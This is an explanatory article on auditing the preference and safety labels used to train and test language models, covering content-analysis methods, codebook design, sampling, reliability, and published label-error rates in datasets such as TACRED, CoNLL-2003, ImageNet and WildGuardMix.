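# Auditing Preference and Safety Labels with Content Analysis

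## What is a label audit, and how does it differ from looking at examples?

A label audit is a systematic check of the labels in a dataset. The auditors write rules for what each label means, draw a sample of items, have coders label those items again without seeing the original labels, and estimate how many of the original labels break the rules. Developers of large language models depend on labels to train and test their models, and they often check those labels by reading a few labeled examples. An audit instead uses content analysis, a method social scientists developed for studying newspapers and other texts.

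Much of the training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training models with human feedback, gives an example. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and starts every sentence with g. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and does not follow the rule. The label marks the first poem as chosen. A developer can easily produce such a pair by asking a model for the poem once with the letter rule and once without, then attaching the prompt that includes the rule to both answers.

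A safety label records whether a prompt or a response is harmful, or which kind of harm it involves. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and an annotator labels the prompt "harmful: dangerous substances". Whether that label is right depends on the rule the annotator was applying.

### What developers do with the labels

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance that an annotator would choose the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability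 of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model from before training as the baseline. Under either method, a reversed label pushes the model toward the response that should have been rejected. In a safety test, the labels serve as the answer key, so a filter that judged every prompt correctly would score only 95% if 5% of the prompts were mislabeled as harmful or safe.

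The training signal is also less detailed than the annotator's judgment. Some teams ask annotators to grade how strongly they prefer a response on an eight-point scale, but as Lambert notes, they still reduce the grade to a binary choice before training a reward model, so slight and strong preferences become the same label.

### Content analysis, reliability and validity

Content analysis began at the end of the nineteenth century, when researchers measured how many column inches newspapers gave to a subject. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff gave the modern definition, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) quotes as "a research technique for making replicable and valid inferences from texts". A fuller version, in Reiter's (2023) lecture slides *Content Analysis Framework*, adds that these inferences are about the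 contexts in which people use the texts. For a safety label, that context is a person reading the response and perhaps acting on it.

The definition requires inferences to be both replicable and valid, and these are separate demands. An inference is replicable if other coders using the same codebook would assign the same codes. Reliability is the degree to which they do, or to which one coder does at two different times. Validity is the degree to which the codes capture the concept the researchers intended. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, explains that when data are unreliable, researchers cannot be sure what they are analysing and are less likely to reach a valid conclusion.

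Reliable labels can still be invalid. Suppose three coders check 100 responses about medicines for harmful advice. All three treat any mention of a dose as a danger sign, so they code the same 40 responses as harmful and agree perfectly. But those 40 responses only repeat the dose printed on the packet, while the coders pass as safe a response that tells a heart patient to stop taking a prescribed drug, because it mentions no dose. More coders with the same habit would not expose the mistake, but a pharmacist might.

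Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Four of the ten acknowledged that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels. Most of the managers among them still pursued high agreement because they felt outsiders would not accept the labels without it. Reliability also includes whether one coder gives the same item the same code twice, but almost nobody measured this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported measuring it.

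### What reading a few rows leaves out

Informal inspection is common even at well-equipped companies. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked with such data. All ten scanned it by eye in spreadsheets. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers. Eight of them looked over a subset of labels to see whether they passed a "sniff test", and did not document or publish what they found.

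Reading examples is quick and can turn up problems that nobody thought to put in a codebook, but it can't support a statement about the dataset. Someone who reads the first ten rows hasn't decided whether the conclusion is about the whole file, one vendor's batch, or the work of whichever annotator filled the top of the spreadsheet. Those rows also aren't a random sample. Model developers in the Google study reported opening the training data only when a model's outputs surprised them. That works well for finding a fault, but it is a poor way to learn how common faults are. Software that flags suspicious labels has the same limitation. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend random sampling for estimating an error rate because a sample of flagged items can bias the estimate.

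Someone who looks through examples without written categories judges them by a private standard, which can drift between row 3 and row 300 and which a colleague cannot repeat. They also usually work alone and can see the existing label, which can sway their judgment. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which people who annotated alongside a language model adopted labels they would not have chosen by themselves. Independent coders avoid this influence because they see neither the original label nor each other's codes.

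Checking only a few labels also leaves a wide margin of error. If a reader checks 20 labels drawn at random from a large dataset and finds no mistakes, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%. The first 20 rows would not support even that conclusion, because they are not a random sample.

### How dataset makers have checked quality

The most detailed record of older practice is *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), which covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, drawn from a catalogue as of November 2022. Of these papers, 314 reported human annotation or validation. Among the papers with human annotation, 52% reported some measure of agreement, but only 18% reported an error rate, and about a third mentioned no way of estimating quality. Pilot studies appeared in 22% and annotator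 training in 18%. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in roughly 30% of the papers.

Among the papers that reported an error rate, the median was 6%. Most of these rates were estimated from a subset of the data, with a median size of 200 items. The creators tended to pick a round number for the sample size, and none gave a statistical reason for their choice.

TACRED is a dataset for training systems to extract relations such as who works for whom. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later checked all of the labels and found an error rate of 23.9%. If the 300 were a random draw, the 95% interval around 6.7% runs from about 4% to 10%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Either the draw was not random, or the two teams judged the labels by different standards. In their survey, Klie and colleagues use this case to argue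 for larger samples, but a larger sample would not have fixed either problem. An audit needs written rules and independent coders as well as enough items.

The survey also has weaknesses. One person coded every paper, rechecking the work in several rounds instead of using a second coder. And researchers may have carried out checks that their papers don't mention.

Newer evidence suggests that overall reporting about annotation improved until about 2022 and more slowly afterwards. *Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 conference papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 41 papers, the model matched the adjudicated answers about as often as two people matched each other (79.9% against 79.2%). The papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but reported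 training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. Klie and colleagues found almost the same figure for training, although the two samples differ too much for a strict comparison. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's outputs gave less detail than papers that built a dataset.

Hate-speech datasets are closely related to safety datasets, and their record on quality assurance is no better. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 69 datasets, around half of those surveyed, reported no quality assurance or were unclear about it. Twenty-four datasets involved meetings to discuss the annotation, but the documentation for only ten of those mentioned refining the guidelines as a result.

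A dataset's quality check may also miss many errors. *Datasets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a second review of 100 human annotations about machine-learning papers. All 100 had already passed quality assurance, but 26% were wrong. If they were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%, and even 18% would be a poor result for data that had passed a quality check.

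It is harder to find out what AI developers do with their own labels. Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Contracts with data vendors often forbid release by default. Some developers do disclose details. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, compares several labelling procedures against a set of human labels. Agreement with those labels rose when people guided the LLM judge, a language model prompted to label text, and rose again when the developers added retrieved examples. The developers also repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous that trained annotators could not confidently choose. Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence than an error rate, because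 the human labels may be wrong too.

### Four things an audit can find

When a coder's label differs from the original, the original may be wrong, or the coder may have made a mistake. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) presents a procedure for auditing codebooks that language models apply. For each disputed case, the auditor first checks whether the rules as written settle it.

If the rules show that the original label is wrong, the auditors have found a label error, and the remedy is to correct the label. In the goldfish pair, a label favouring "In circles bright" would be an error, because the prompt specifies the letter and anyone can check it.

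The question about household cleaners is harder. Suppose the rule tells annotators to mark a prompt as harmful if it asks for information on making a dangerous substance. A list of cleaners that nobody should mix is both a safety warning and a recipe, and the rule gives annotators no basis for choosing between the two. Changing the one label would fix very little, because the defect is in the rule and the next annotator would face the same problem. The auditors have to amend the rule and recheck every item it affects.

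A close-knit team can overlook such defects. Tai and Li cite a codebook for sorting politicians' statements about European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached 0.78 on an agreement coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Independent coders working from the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some of the distinctions in discussion without writing them down. Tai and Li also separate out disputes that need a new criterion rather than clearer wording. Whether a company wants its chatbot to name dangerous mixtures at all may be such a dispute, and the auditors should refer it to whoever owns the policy.

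Sometimes the item itself is faulty. Both responses may break off mid-sentence, be identical, or be so bad that the rules give no reason to prefer either. If the scale has no tie option, the annotator must still pick one, and the dataset then records a preference that nobody had. Auditors should remove or replace a pair if the rules give no basis for choosing between the responses. Some pairs of bad responses are still usable. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

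The last possibility is a real difference of judgment. If both goldfish poems had kept to the letter g, one careful reader might have preferred the plainer poem and another the more ornate one, with neither making a mistake. In content analysis, *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues that some texts are truly ambiguous, and that the resulting "valid disagreement" is replicable and so reflects a property of the text rather than a failure of measurement. For preference data, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples showed disagreement and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. An auditor who counted every split as an error would therefore be mistaken most of the time. These figures don't cap the total error rate, since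 annotators who agree can also be wrong.

Confusing these findings harms people as well as data. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected the work and withheld pay, when unclear instructions or undecidable items were the more likely cause. Their own classification of annotation problems resembles the four findings here but adds the wrong sort of annotator, which rereading the text may never reveal. For example, a language model's label may look flawless but be useless as a record of what people prefer.

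### The steps of an audit

1. The auditors state what they want to know, which labels make up the population, and what the unit of coding is.
2. They write a codebook and try it on items that they will not use in the audit itself.
3. They choose a margin of error, or a standard for accepting or rejecting a batch, and draw a random sample large enough to meet it.
4. At least two coders label the sampled items independently, without seeing the original labels.
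5. The auditors measure agreement between the coders and, if it is too low, revise the codebook and have the coders label fresh items.
6. They compare the coders' labels with the originals and adjudicate every mismatch, along with every item on which the coders disagreed.
7. They record each disputed case as a label error, a defect in the rules, a faulty item or a real difference of judgment, unless the coder simply slipped.
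8. They report the error rate with its margin of error, and publish the codebook, the sampling method and the individual codes where they can.
9. They correct the labels, rules or items at fault, and test any revised rule on items that played no part in the revision.

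## How often are labels in language datasets wrong, and how is that established?

Published error rates for well-known text datasets range from about 1% to 24%. Part of that spread arises because some labeling tasks are harder than others, but much of it comes from which items researchers checked, whether they could see the existing label, and what they counted as an error. For TACRED alone, two studies estimated error rates of 6.7% and 23.9%, and annotators in a third changed about half of the labels they examined.

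### Corrections of older test sets

The best-known study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), covers ten test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers first used software to flag labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted. Five crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, then reviewed each flagged item and chose the given label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, which put the average error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. Rates in the three text datasets ranged from 1.1% for newsgroup posts to 3.9% for Amazon reviews.

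In IMDB, a test set of 25,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The software flagged 1,310 reviews, and the workers confirmed 725 of them as errors, or 2.9% of the set. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of the 725. For the other 552, no answer got a majority, and many of those reviews may be mixed. Counting only the 173 clear reversals would lower the rate to 0.7%. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), which compares methods for finding bad labels, draws on the same corrections but lists 499 errors in 24,799 reviews.

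CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news reports from 1996 in which experts labeled names as people, organizations, locations or miscellaneous. Several teams have corrected its English test set. For one correction, researchers checked the items that 17 models had flagged and fixed the errors by hand. *Annotation Error Detection* reports that 217 of the 3,380 sentences in that version, or 6.4%, had label errors. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) reports 186 sentences, or 5.4%, based on a different correction.

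The error rate also depends on the unit of coding. Those 217 sentences contain 262 wrongly labeled names out of 5,505, or 4.8%. The test set may also differ from the rest of the data. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) cites a count in which 7.45% of the name labels in the test set were wrong, but only 3.76% in the dataset as a whole.

*CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) compares three corrected versions of this test set, which differ from the original in 105, 309 and 565 token labels (a token is roughly a word). The team that made the most changes had also changed the labeling guidelines. Under the original guidelines, "Japan" in a football report is a location when it means the national side, while a local club named after its town is an organization. That team labeled both as organizations, which is more consistent, but many of its 565 changes therefore overturn labels that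 were correct under the original guidelines. Rueda and colleagues kept the original guidelines and adopted this version's label in only 4.9% of the cases where it conflicted with theirs.

The two smaller corrections conflict on 276 tokens. Rueda and colleagues checked these by hand and judged one version correct 69% of the time and the other 27%. Both were wrong in ten cases, so even a published correction needs checking.

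The gap between the two estimates comes at least partly from a change of standard. It doesn't come from a skewed sample, because TACRED's creators drew theirs at random. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) rewrote some of the definitions before having crowd workers relabel the whole dataset for *Re-TACRED*. The label for the city of an organization's headquarters, for example, became a label for any city where it has a branch. Under the new definitions, a sentence in which "Holly" shows off "her" jewelry expresses an identity relation between the two words, and such sentences make up nearly a tenth of TACRED. Three quarters of the changed labels had originally been "no relation".

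Part of the 23.9% therefore comes from differences between the two codebooks, and part comes from annotation errors. The original task made some errors unavoidable because annotators could choose only relations that fitted the types already assigned to the two names, such as person or organization. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% had a wrong type, which could leave annotators with no correct option.

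### Checking only the suspicious items

The highest TACRED figure comes from *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), which was not designed to estimate the dataset's error rate. The study ran 49 models and gave trained annotators the sentences that at least half of the models got wrong. The annotators changed 49.9% of those labels in the test set. They changed 8.9% in a control group of sentences that most of the models got right.

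The first figure would be badly wrong as an error rate for TACRED. The changes total 998 of the 15,509 test labels, or 6.4%. This is a minimum, because nobody in this study rechecked the remaining 13,000 or so sentences. The control group can't be used to estimate the error rate among those sentences. Alt and colleagues chose up to 20 sentences for each relation, so the group contains very few of the "no relation" labels that make up about four fifths of the dataset.

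Models do badly on items that are hard and on items that are mislabeled, so selecting the items they fail collects both. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of images rather than text, because people have relabeled all 50,000 of its validation images twice. By one relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong. Developers who build a "hard" benchmark by keeping whatever current models fail are likely to collect wrong labels in the same way. Careful selection by people afterwards may correct this. The makers of ImageNet-A had annotators pick out clear images after filtering, and Guo's blind check put its error rate at 10%, no higher than ImageNet's.

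A filter also misses errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,000 ImageNet images that their software had not flagged, and the experts judged 16% of them mislabeled. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. But more than half of the extra errors were images that showed both the labeled object and another object the model had predicted. Guo accepts a label if the object appears anywhere in the image, which helps explain the lower figure of 11.1%.

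So a filtered study can at most set a lower limit on the error rate, and only for readers who accept its definition of an error. Klie and colleagues advise anyone estimating the rate directly to sample whole sentences in tasks such as marking names, because the labels within a sentence depend on one another.

### Re-checks of benchmarks for language models

Recent re-checks also mostly start with a filter, because checking every item takes too much work. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents. The revisers began with questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and they changed an official answer only when they could show it was wrong. They left about 95 other entries unchanged because they could not prove the official answers wrong, even though a capable system disagreed with those answers. They acknowledge that the benchmark's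 overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit of a medical calculation benchmark flagged labels in 40 of the 55 question types. Some labels were based on values misread from the patient's record, others on values combined incorrectly, and some questions had no answer. Human reviewers agreed with the audit in all seven reviews, but a sample that small only rules out agreement rates below about 65% at 95% confidence. The reviewers were also judging errors that the audit had already pointed out to them.

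Annotators for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. They did not see the evaluated models' answers, so the corrections could not favor one model's way of reasoning. They also recorded ambiguous sentences separately from errors, which is good practice, but there is no standard test for ambiguity. According to the paper, other criteria would be equally defensible and could change the counts.

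The widest of these re-checks, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), covers both multiple-choice benchmarks and benchmarks made of preference pairs. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that can pick out questions on which stronger candidates do worse. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, against 3% of the items it did not flag. Even a 3% rate can leave many such items undetected. If the method flagged 300 items in a benchmark of 10,000, those rates would mean 243 mislabeled or subjective items among the flagged ones and 291 among the rest. Both percentages count real differences of judgment as well as label errors.

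Some of the errors Land and Bikel found came from earlier datasets. Because new labels are expensive, developers often build a benchmark out of existing datasets and copy the mistakes along with the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a re-annotation of ImageNet, suggests that the error rate can rise in the process, since benchmarks derived from ImageNet had error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of ImageNet itself. An auditor who finds a cluster of errors should look for the dataset they came from, since other benchmarks may contain the same items.

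### Two re-checks of safety labels

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using tools, each labeled safe or unsafe. Unsafe records are also labeled for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Five reviewers from the author team checked the whole set and could see the existing labels as they worked. Two reviewed each record independently, and a third settled disagreements. They changed any label that the record did not adequately support.

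The reviewers changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe/unsafe verdicts, but they made 165 corrections to the finer labels, spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe records. An audit of the verdicts alone would have found almost no errors. The low error rate for verdicts may not carry over to labels that people assign to real conversations, because Li and colleagues generated each record from a plan that specified whether it should be safe, then used a language model to remove records that did not match their labels before the reviewers saw them.

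The second re-check used much harder material and gave a much less reassuring result. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training filters that detect harmful requests, and had six students label them again to create a new dataset called AIMS. They kept prompts to which a group of three classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. In an appendix, they also describe the prompts as ones misclassified by a strong guard model, which is a model that screens for harmful content. The students could not see the original labels or each other's answers.

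The new safe/harmful label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts. Of all the prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise a request as something like fiction or research, than among plain ones (18.7% versus 7.0%).

The 27.5% figure measures how often the students' labels differed from the original ones, and it shouldn't be read as an error rate, even for these prompts alone. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labeled, the students' Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient, was 0.55. If safe and harmful prompts were about equally common, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, not much less often than they disagreed with the original labels. For the other 1,050 prompts, the new label is one student's judgment. The study shows that hard prompts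 get unstable labels, but not which of two conflicting labels is right.

### Showing the label, hiding it, and adjudicating

ATBench's reviewers saw an existing label and confirmed or changed it, while the AIMS students coded from scratch. Reviewers who see a label will probably find fewer errors. A coder working from scratch has to choose a category, but a reviewer only has to decide whether the existing label is acceptable. For example, the written rule could not settle how to label the question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, so a reviewer could reasonably leave either "harmful" or "safe" in place. Agreeing is also quicker than working out an alternative.

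ATBench offers some evidence that displayed labels influence reviewers. Reviewers who could see the existing labels changed 13% of those for how the agent failed. Li and colleagues also had three graduate students independently code 50 of the unsafe records, choosing among 14 ways of failing, and their codes differed from the corrected labels 33% of the time. For the source of the risk, reviewers changed 13% of labels and students differed on 15%. For the harm, the figures were 7% and 15%. The gap is widest where the categories are hardest to tell apart, which is where a displayed label should have the most influence. This evidence is only suggestive, because a single student makes slips that two reviewers and a tiebreaker would catch, and 50 records is a small sample.

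Seeing a suggested label also seems to affect the correction people make, as in the research Harvey and colleagues cite on people who annotate alongside a language model. In the ImageNet study, Northcutt and colleagues gave crowd workers and experts the same flagged images and the same two candidate labels. Both groups rejected the original label about equally often (42% and 41%), but the crowd workers accepted the model's suggested replacement for 25% of the images, against 18% for the experts, who more often answered that neither label fitted. Haste may explain some of this difference, since the crowd workers spent five seconds on an image and the experts spent 67.

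Coding from scratch has the opposite weakness, because every mistake by the new coder looks like an error in the old label. But it doesn't always produce the higher error rate. In one of ImageNet's two relabelings, raters accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, and the estimated share of wrong labels was 15.7%. In the other, annotators marked every noticeable object from scratch, which gave the 11.1% quoted above. According to Guo, the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

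Adjudication addresses the slips by having someone recheck each mismatch and decide which label the rules support. The table shows how the main studies combined these elements.

| Re-check | Who checked | Which items | Original label | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Five crowd workers per item | Items flagged by software | Shown beside a model's suggestion | Fewer than three of five backed the label |
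| Alt and colleagues | Two trained annotators, then a third | Items most models got wrong, plus controls | Among the options, origin hidden | Final label differed |
| Stoica and colleagues | Screened crowd workers | Whole dataset | Workers chose from a list of relations | New label differed, under revised rules |
| Rueda and colleagues | The authors | Conflicts between corrected versions, plus errors all had missed | Visible | Original guidelines supported another label |
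| Li and colleagues | Two reviewers from the author team, then a third | Whole dataset | Shown | Record did not adequately support the label |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Six students, mostly one per prompt | Prompts that classifiers were unsure about | Hidden | New label differed |

Alt and colleagues come closest to a design worth copying. They listed the original label alphabetically among the other options without marking it as the original, so annotators could choose it but had no reason to defer to it. But the third annotator, who settled disagreements, was allowed to consider the original label, so it still had some influence. An auditor can avoid this by showing the adjudicator the competing labels without saying where each one came from.

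Using experts does not remove the need for this procedure. The experts who reviewed ImageNet agreed on only 77% of the images at first and settled the rest together. An adjudicator's decision is only one more opinion if the rules leave the case open.

### Do label errors change which model ranks first?

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking hardly changed. But when they scored the models only on the images whose labels they had corrected, the top model fell to 29th place and the last rose to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such images in the test set rose from about 3% to 9%.

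That reversal calls for some caution because the selection of images and labels may have favored models that make predictions similar to ResNet-50's. Northcutt and colleagues used ResNet-50 to find the suspicious images and propose the replacement labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place when models were scored against those labels. The ranking was stable at the error rates they measured, although the paper's title describes benchmarks as destabilized.

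Later work supports, with some qualifications, the finding that model rankings are stable when labels are corrected. Guo rescored models using corrected labels on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had misclassified. In that part, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, but the corrections moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

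On TACRED, Stoica and colleagues compared three models by F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false relations. The models scored 66.2, 66.3 and 69.7 under the old labels, and 79.4, 80.3 and 85.3 under the new ones. Their overall ranking stayed the same, but the gaps between them grew. For relations between two people, the weakest model overall led the middle one by ten points under the old labels but trailed it by one point under the new ones. These results also reflect the changed definitions, so they don't isolate the effect of correcting errors.

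Label errors matter more when models score near the maximum. The best models score above 94 on CoNLL-2003, where 5% to 6% of the test sentences contain a label error, so label errors alone could account for a half-point lead. When Rueda and colleagues rescored three leading models on their corrected version of the dataset, all three improved. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* concludes more generally that noisy benchmarks were defensible when models performed far worse than people.

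## How is a codebook written and tested?

A codebook is a set of written rules that coders use to sort texts into categories. Researchers start with the question they want the codes to answer, choose a unit of coding and a set of categories, and write the definitions. They then train coders, try the rules on real items, revise them, and freeze them before the main coding begins.

Suppose a team is auditing a dataset of 20,000 preference pairs that a company plans to train on. The team asks how often annotators chose a response that was harmful, refused a reasonable request or was useless to the person asking, because "Is this dataset any good?" is too broad a question to code. For each pair in its sample, the team will code the chosen response for harm, refusal and usefulness.

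### Units and categories

The unit of coding here is the response. Coders read the prompt and any earlier turns as context, but they assign codes only to the response. The team also decides that a single dangerous sentence makes the whole response harmful, however long it is.

The size of the unit of text affects what coders can see. *Home Style* (Hunter, 2021) splits 414 post-summit speeches by European heads of government into 6,012 paragraphs for coding, because a single sentence can leave out relevant information and a whole speech covers several policy issues.

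Categories can come from theory or from a first reading of the material. Hunter's categories came from theory about how governments present international agreements to voters: claiming credit, sharing it with other countries, shifting blame, or simply describing what happened. Researchers also borrow from earlier projects. *Codebook for Discursive Actor Attribution Analysis*, by Roose, Kousis and colleagues, built on the codebooks of previous studies but had still reached version 11.0 by 2014–2015.

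The hypothetical team takes its idea of harm from the company's safety policy, then reads 50 pairs that it will not use in the audit. Several responses open with a refusal but then supply what the user asked for. The policy has no term for these, so the team codes refusal separately from harm, as full, partial or none. It also codes usefulness separately, because clear instructions for something dangerous are both useful to the person asking and harmful.

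Every variable also needs a rule for items that fit none of its values. Without one, coders tend to put whatever they find difficult into a residual category such as "other" or "unclear". The team allows "cannot tell" only when the response breaks off or depends on an attachment missing from the dataset, and the coder must write down what is missing. A coder who is merely unsure picks the best-fitting value and ticks a separate box for doubt.

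### Writing a definition that coders can apply

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a standard format for codebook entries that both people and language models can use. Each entry has a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs in the category, negative clarifications of what does not, and examples of each with reasons. For example, a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. A negative clarification excludes fights between students and police, which count as violent political demonstrations.

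The extra parts of an entry seem to help, at least when a model does the coding. Halterman and Keith used this format to rewrite the codebook of a project that counts American protests. Agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.48 to 0.61 for one small model and from 0.51 to 0.65 for another. The format made almost no difference for a codebook with 142 categories for party manifestos.

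*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested richer codebook entries on news reports in which one political actor does something to another. Four models averaged 0.457 on a similar scale when they had only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for telling neighboring categories apart. One such rule separates promised aid, which counts as an agreement, from aid that has arrived. The study added the examples and rules together, so it can't show which mattered more.

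The invented team's first draft defines harm this way: "The response contains information that could be used to hurt someone." Two coders apply this definition and disagree about two responses.

The first response answers the question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. It warns that bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas. One coder marks it harmful because a reader could make the gas on purpose. The other marks it harmless because it is meant to prevent an accident.

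A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about a headache, and the response recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding. One coder marks the response harmful, but the other marks it safe because they read "used to hurt someone" in the codebook as covering only attacks on other people.

Each split exposes a different gap. The draft sets no limit on how remote the possible misuse may be, and it does not settle whether bad advice given in good faith counts. Telling the coders to be more careful would not help, because both of them applied the definition reasonably. The team rewrites the entry:

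| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | Code a response as harmful if a person who followed its advice would run a serious risk of injury or illness, or if it gives practical help with injuring someone else. |
| Included | Dangerous advice given in good faith. Amounts, steps or ways to avoid detection that would help an attacker. |
| Excluded | Warnings that name a hazard without explaining how to produce it. Mistakes that put nobody at risk, which count against usefulness instead. |
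| Borderline, harmful | The response recommends ibuprofen to a user who takes warfarin and does not mention bleeding. |
| Borderline, not harmful | The response lists cleaners that nobody should mix, without amounts or instructions. |
| Cannot tell | Use only if the response breaks off or depends on missing material. Write down what is missing. |

The ruling on cleaners is a policy decision, so the team asks the person responsible for the company's safety policy before writing it down. The ruling on ibuprofen doesn't require a policy decision if the policy already covers dangerous medical advice and the draft just didn't reflect it.

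### Harm in itself and harm compared with the other response

The new entry defines harm for a single response, but a preference label records a comparison between two. Suppose the rejected response to the warfarin user recommended ibuprofen three times a day for a week, while the chosen one recommended a single tablet. Both are harmful under the rule, but the label is right because the annotator picked the less dangerous one.

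A chosen response can be harmful and still be correctly labeled if the rejected response is more harmful, so finding that 5% of chosen responses are harmful would not show that 5% of the labels are wrong. The team therefore adds a second code for relative harm, with four values: the first response is more harmful, the second is, both are equally harmful, or neither is harmful. Coders assign this code after seeing both responses in random order, without the original label. They first code the harm of each response separately, because a response can look mild beside a much worse one.

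Relative harm can't replace the first code either, because a response can be the safer of two and still be dangerous. Training on such a pair would push a model toward that response. The label is already correct, so reversing it would push the model toward the more harmful response instead. The company would have to drop the pair or write a safe response to replace one of the two.

When the chosen response is more harmful than the rejected one, the team can count the label as an error only if the annotators' guidelines put safety first. Some projects ask annotators to judge only which response is more helpful, and a label that follows that instruction is correct by the project's rules.

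### Training coders, piloting and freezing the text

Coder training usually starts with practice items. The coders read the codebook, code the same items independently, and compare their reasons wherever their codes differ. These discussions improve agreement, but they also produce rulings that aren't written down. The invented team counts a ruling only after someone has added it to the codebook.

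Codes that require interpretation need more practice than codes for what a text states openly. Webb, McColley and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of code in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*. They coded students' reflections on their courses for the things a student mentioned, such as a class activity, and for how far the student had reasoned about them. In the preference audit, coders can mostly see refusal in the text of a response, but to code usefulness they must judge what the user needed. The team therefore provides more examples and practice items for usefulness.

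Coders may also know things that neither the text nor the codebook contains. One student in the study by Webb and colleagues wrote about helping "Leah" recover from bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange standing in for a patient in a class exercise, and could code the passage accordingly. A language model or an outside coder would probably have taken Leah for a person. Preference data has similar gaps when the annotators saw instructions or earlier messages that the released file leaves out. Better definitions won't fill these gaps, but the team can restore the missing context or mark the item as one that coders can't judge.

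After training, the team pilots the codebook. Suppose two coders independently code 60 responses and disagree about harm on 14 of them, mostly because of the two gaps in the first draft. The team rewrites the entry, then has the coders apply it to 60 responses they have not seen. If they disagree on five, the new wording probably helped. Repeating the test on the original 60 would show very little, because the coders had just discussed how to code them.

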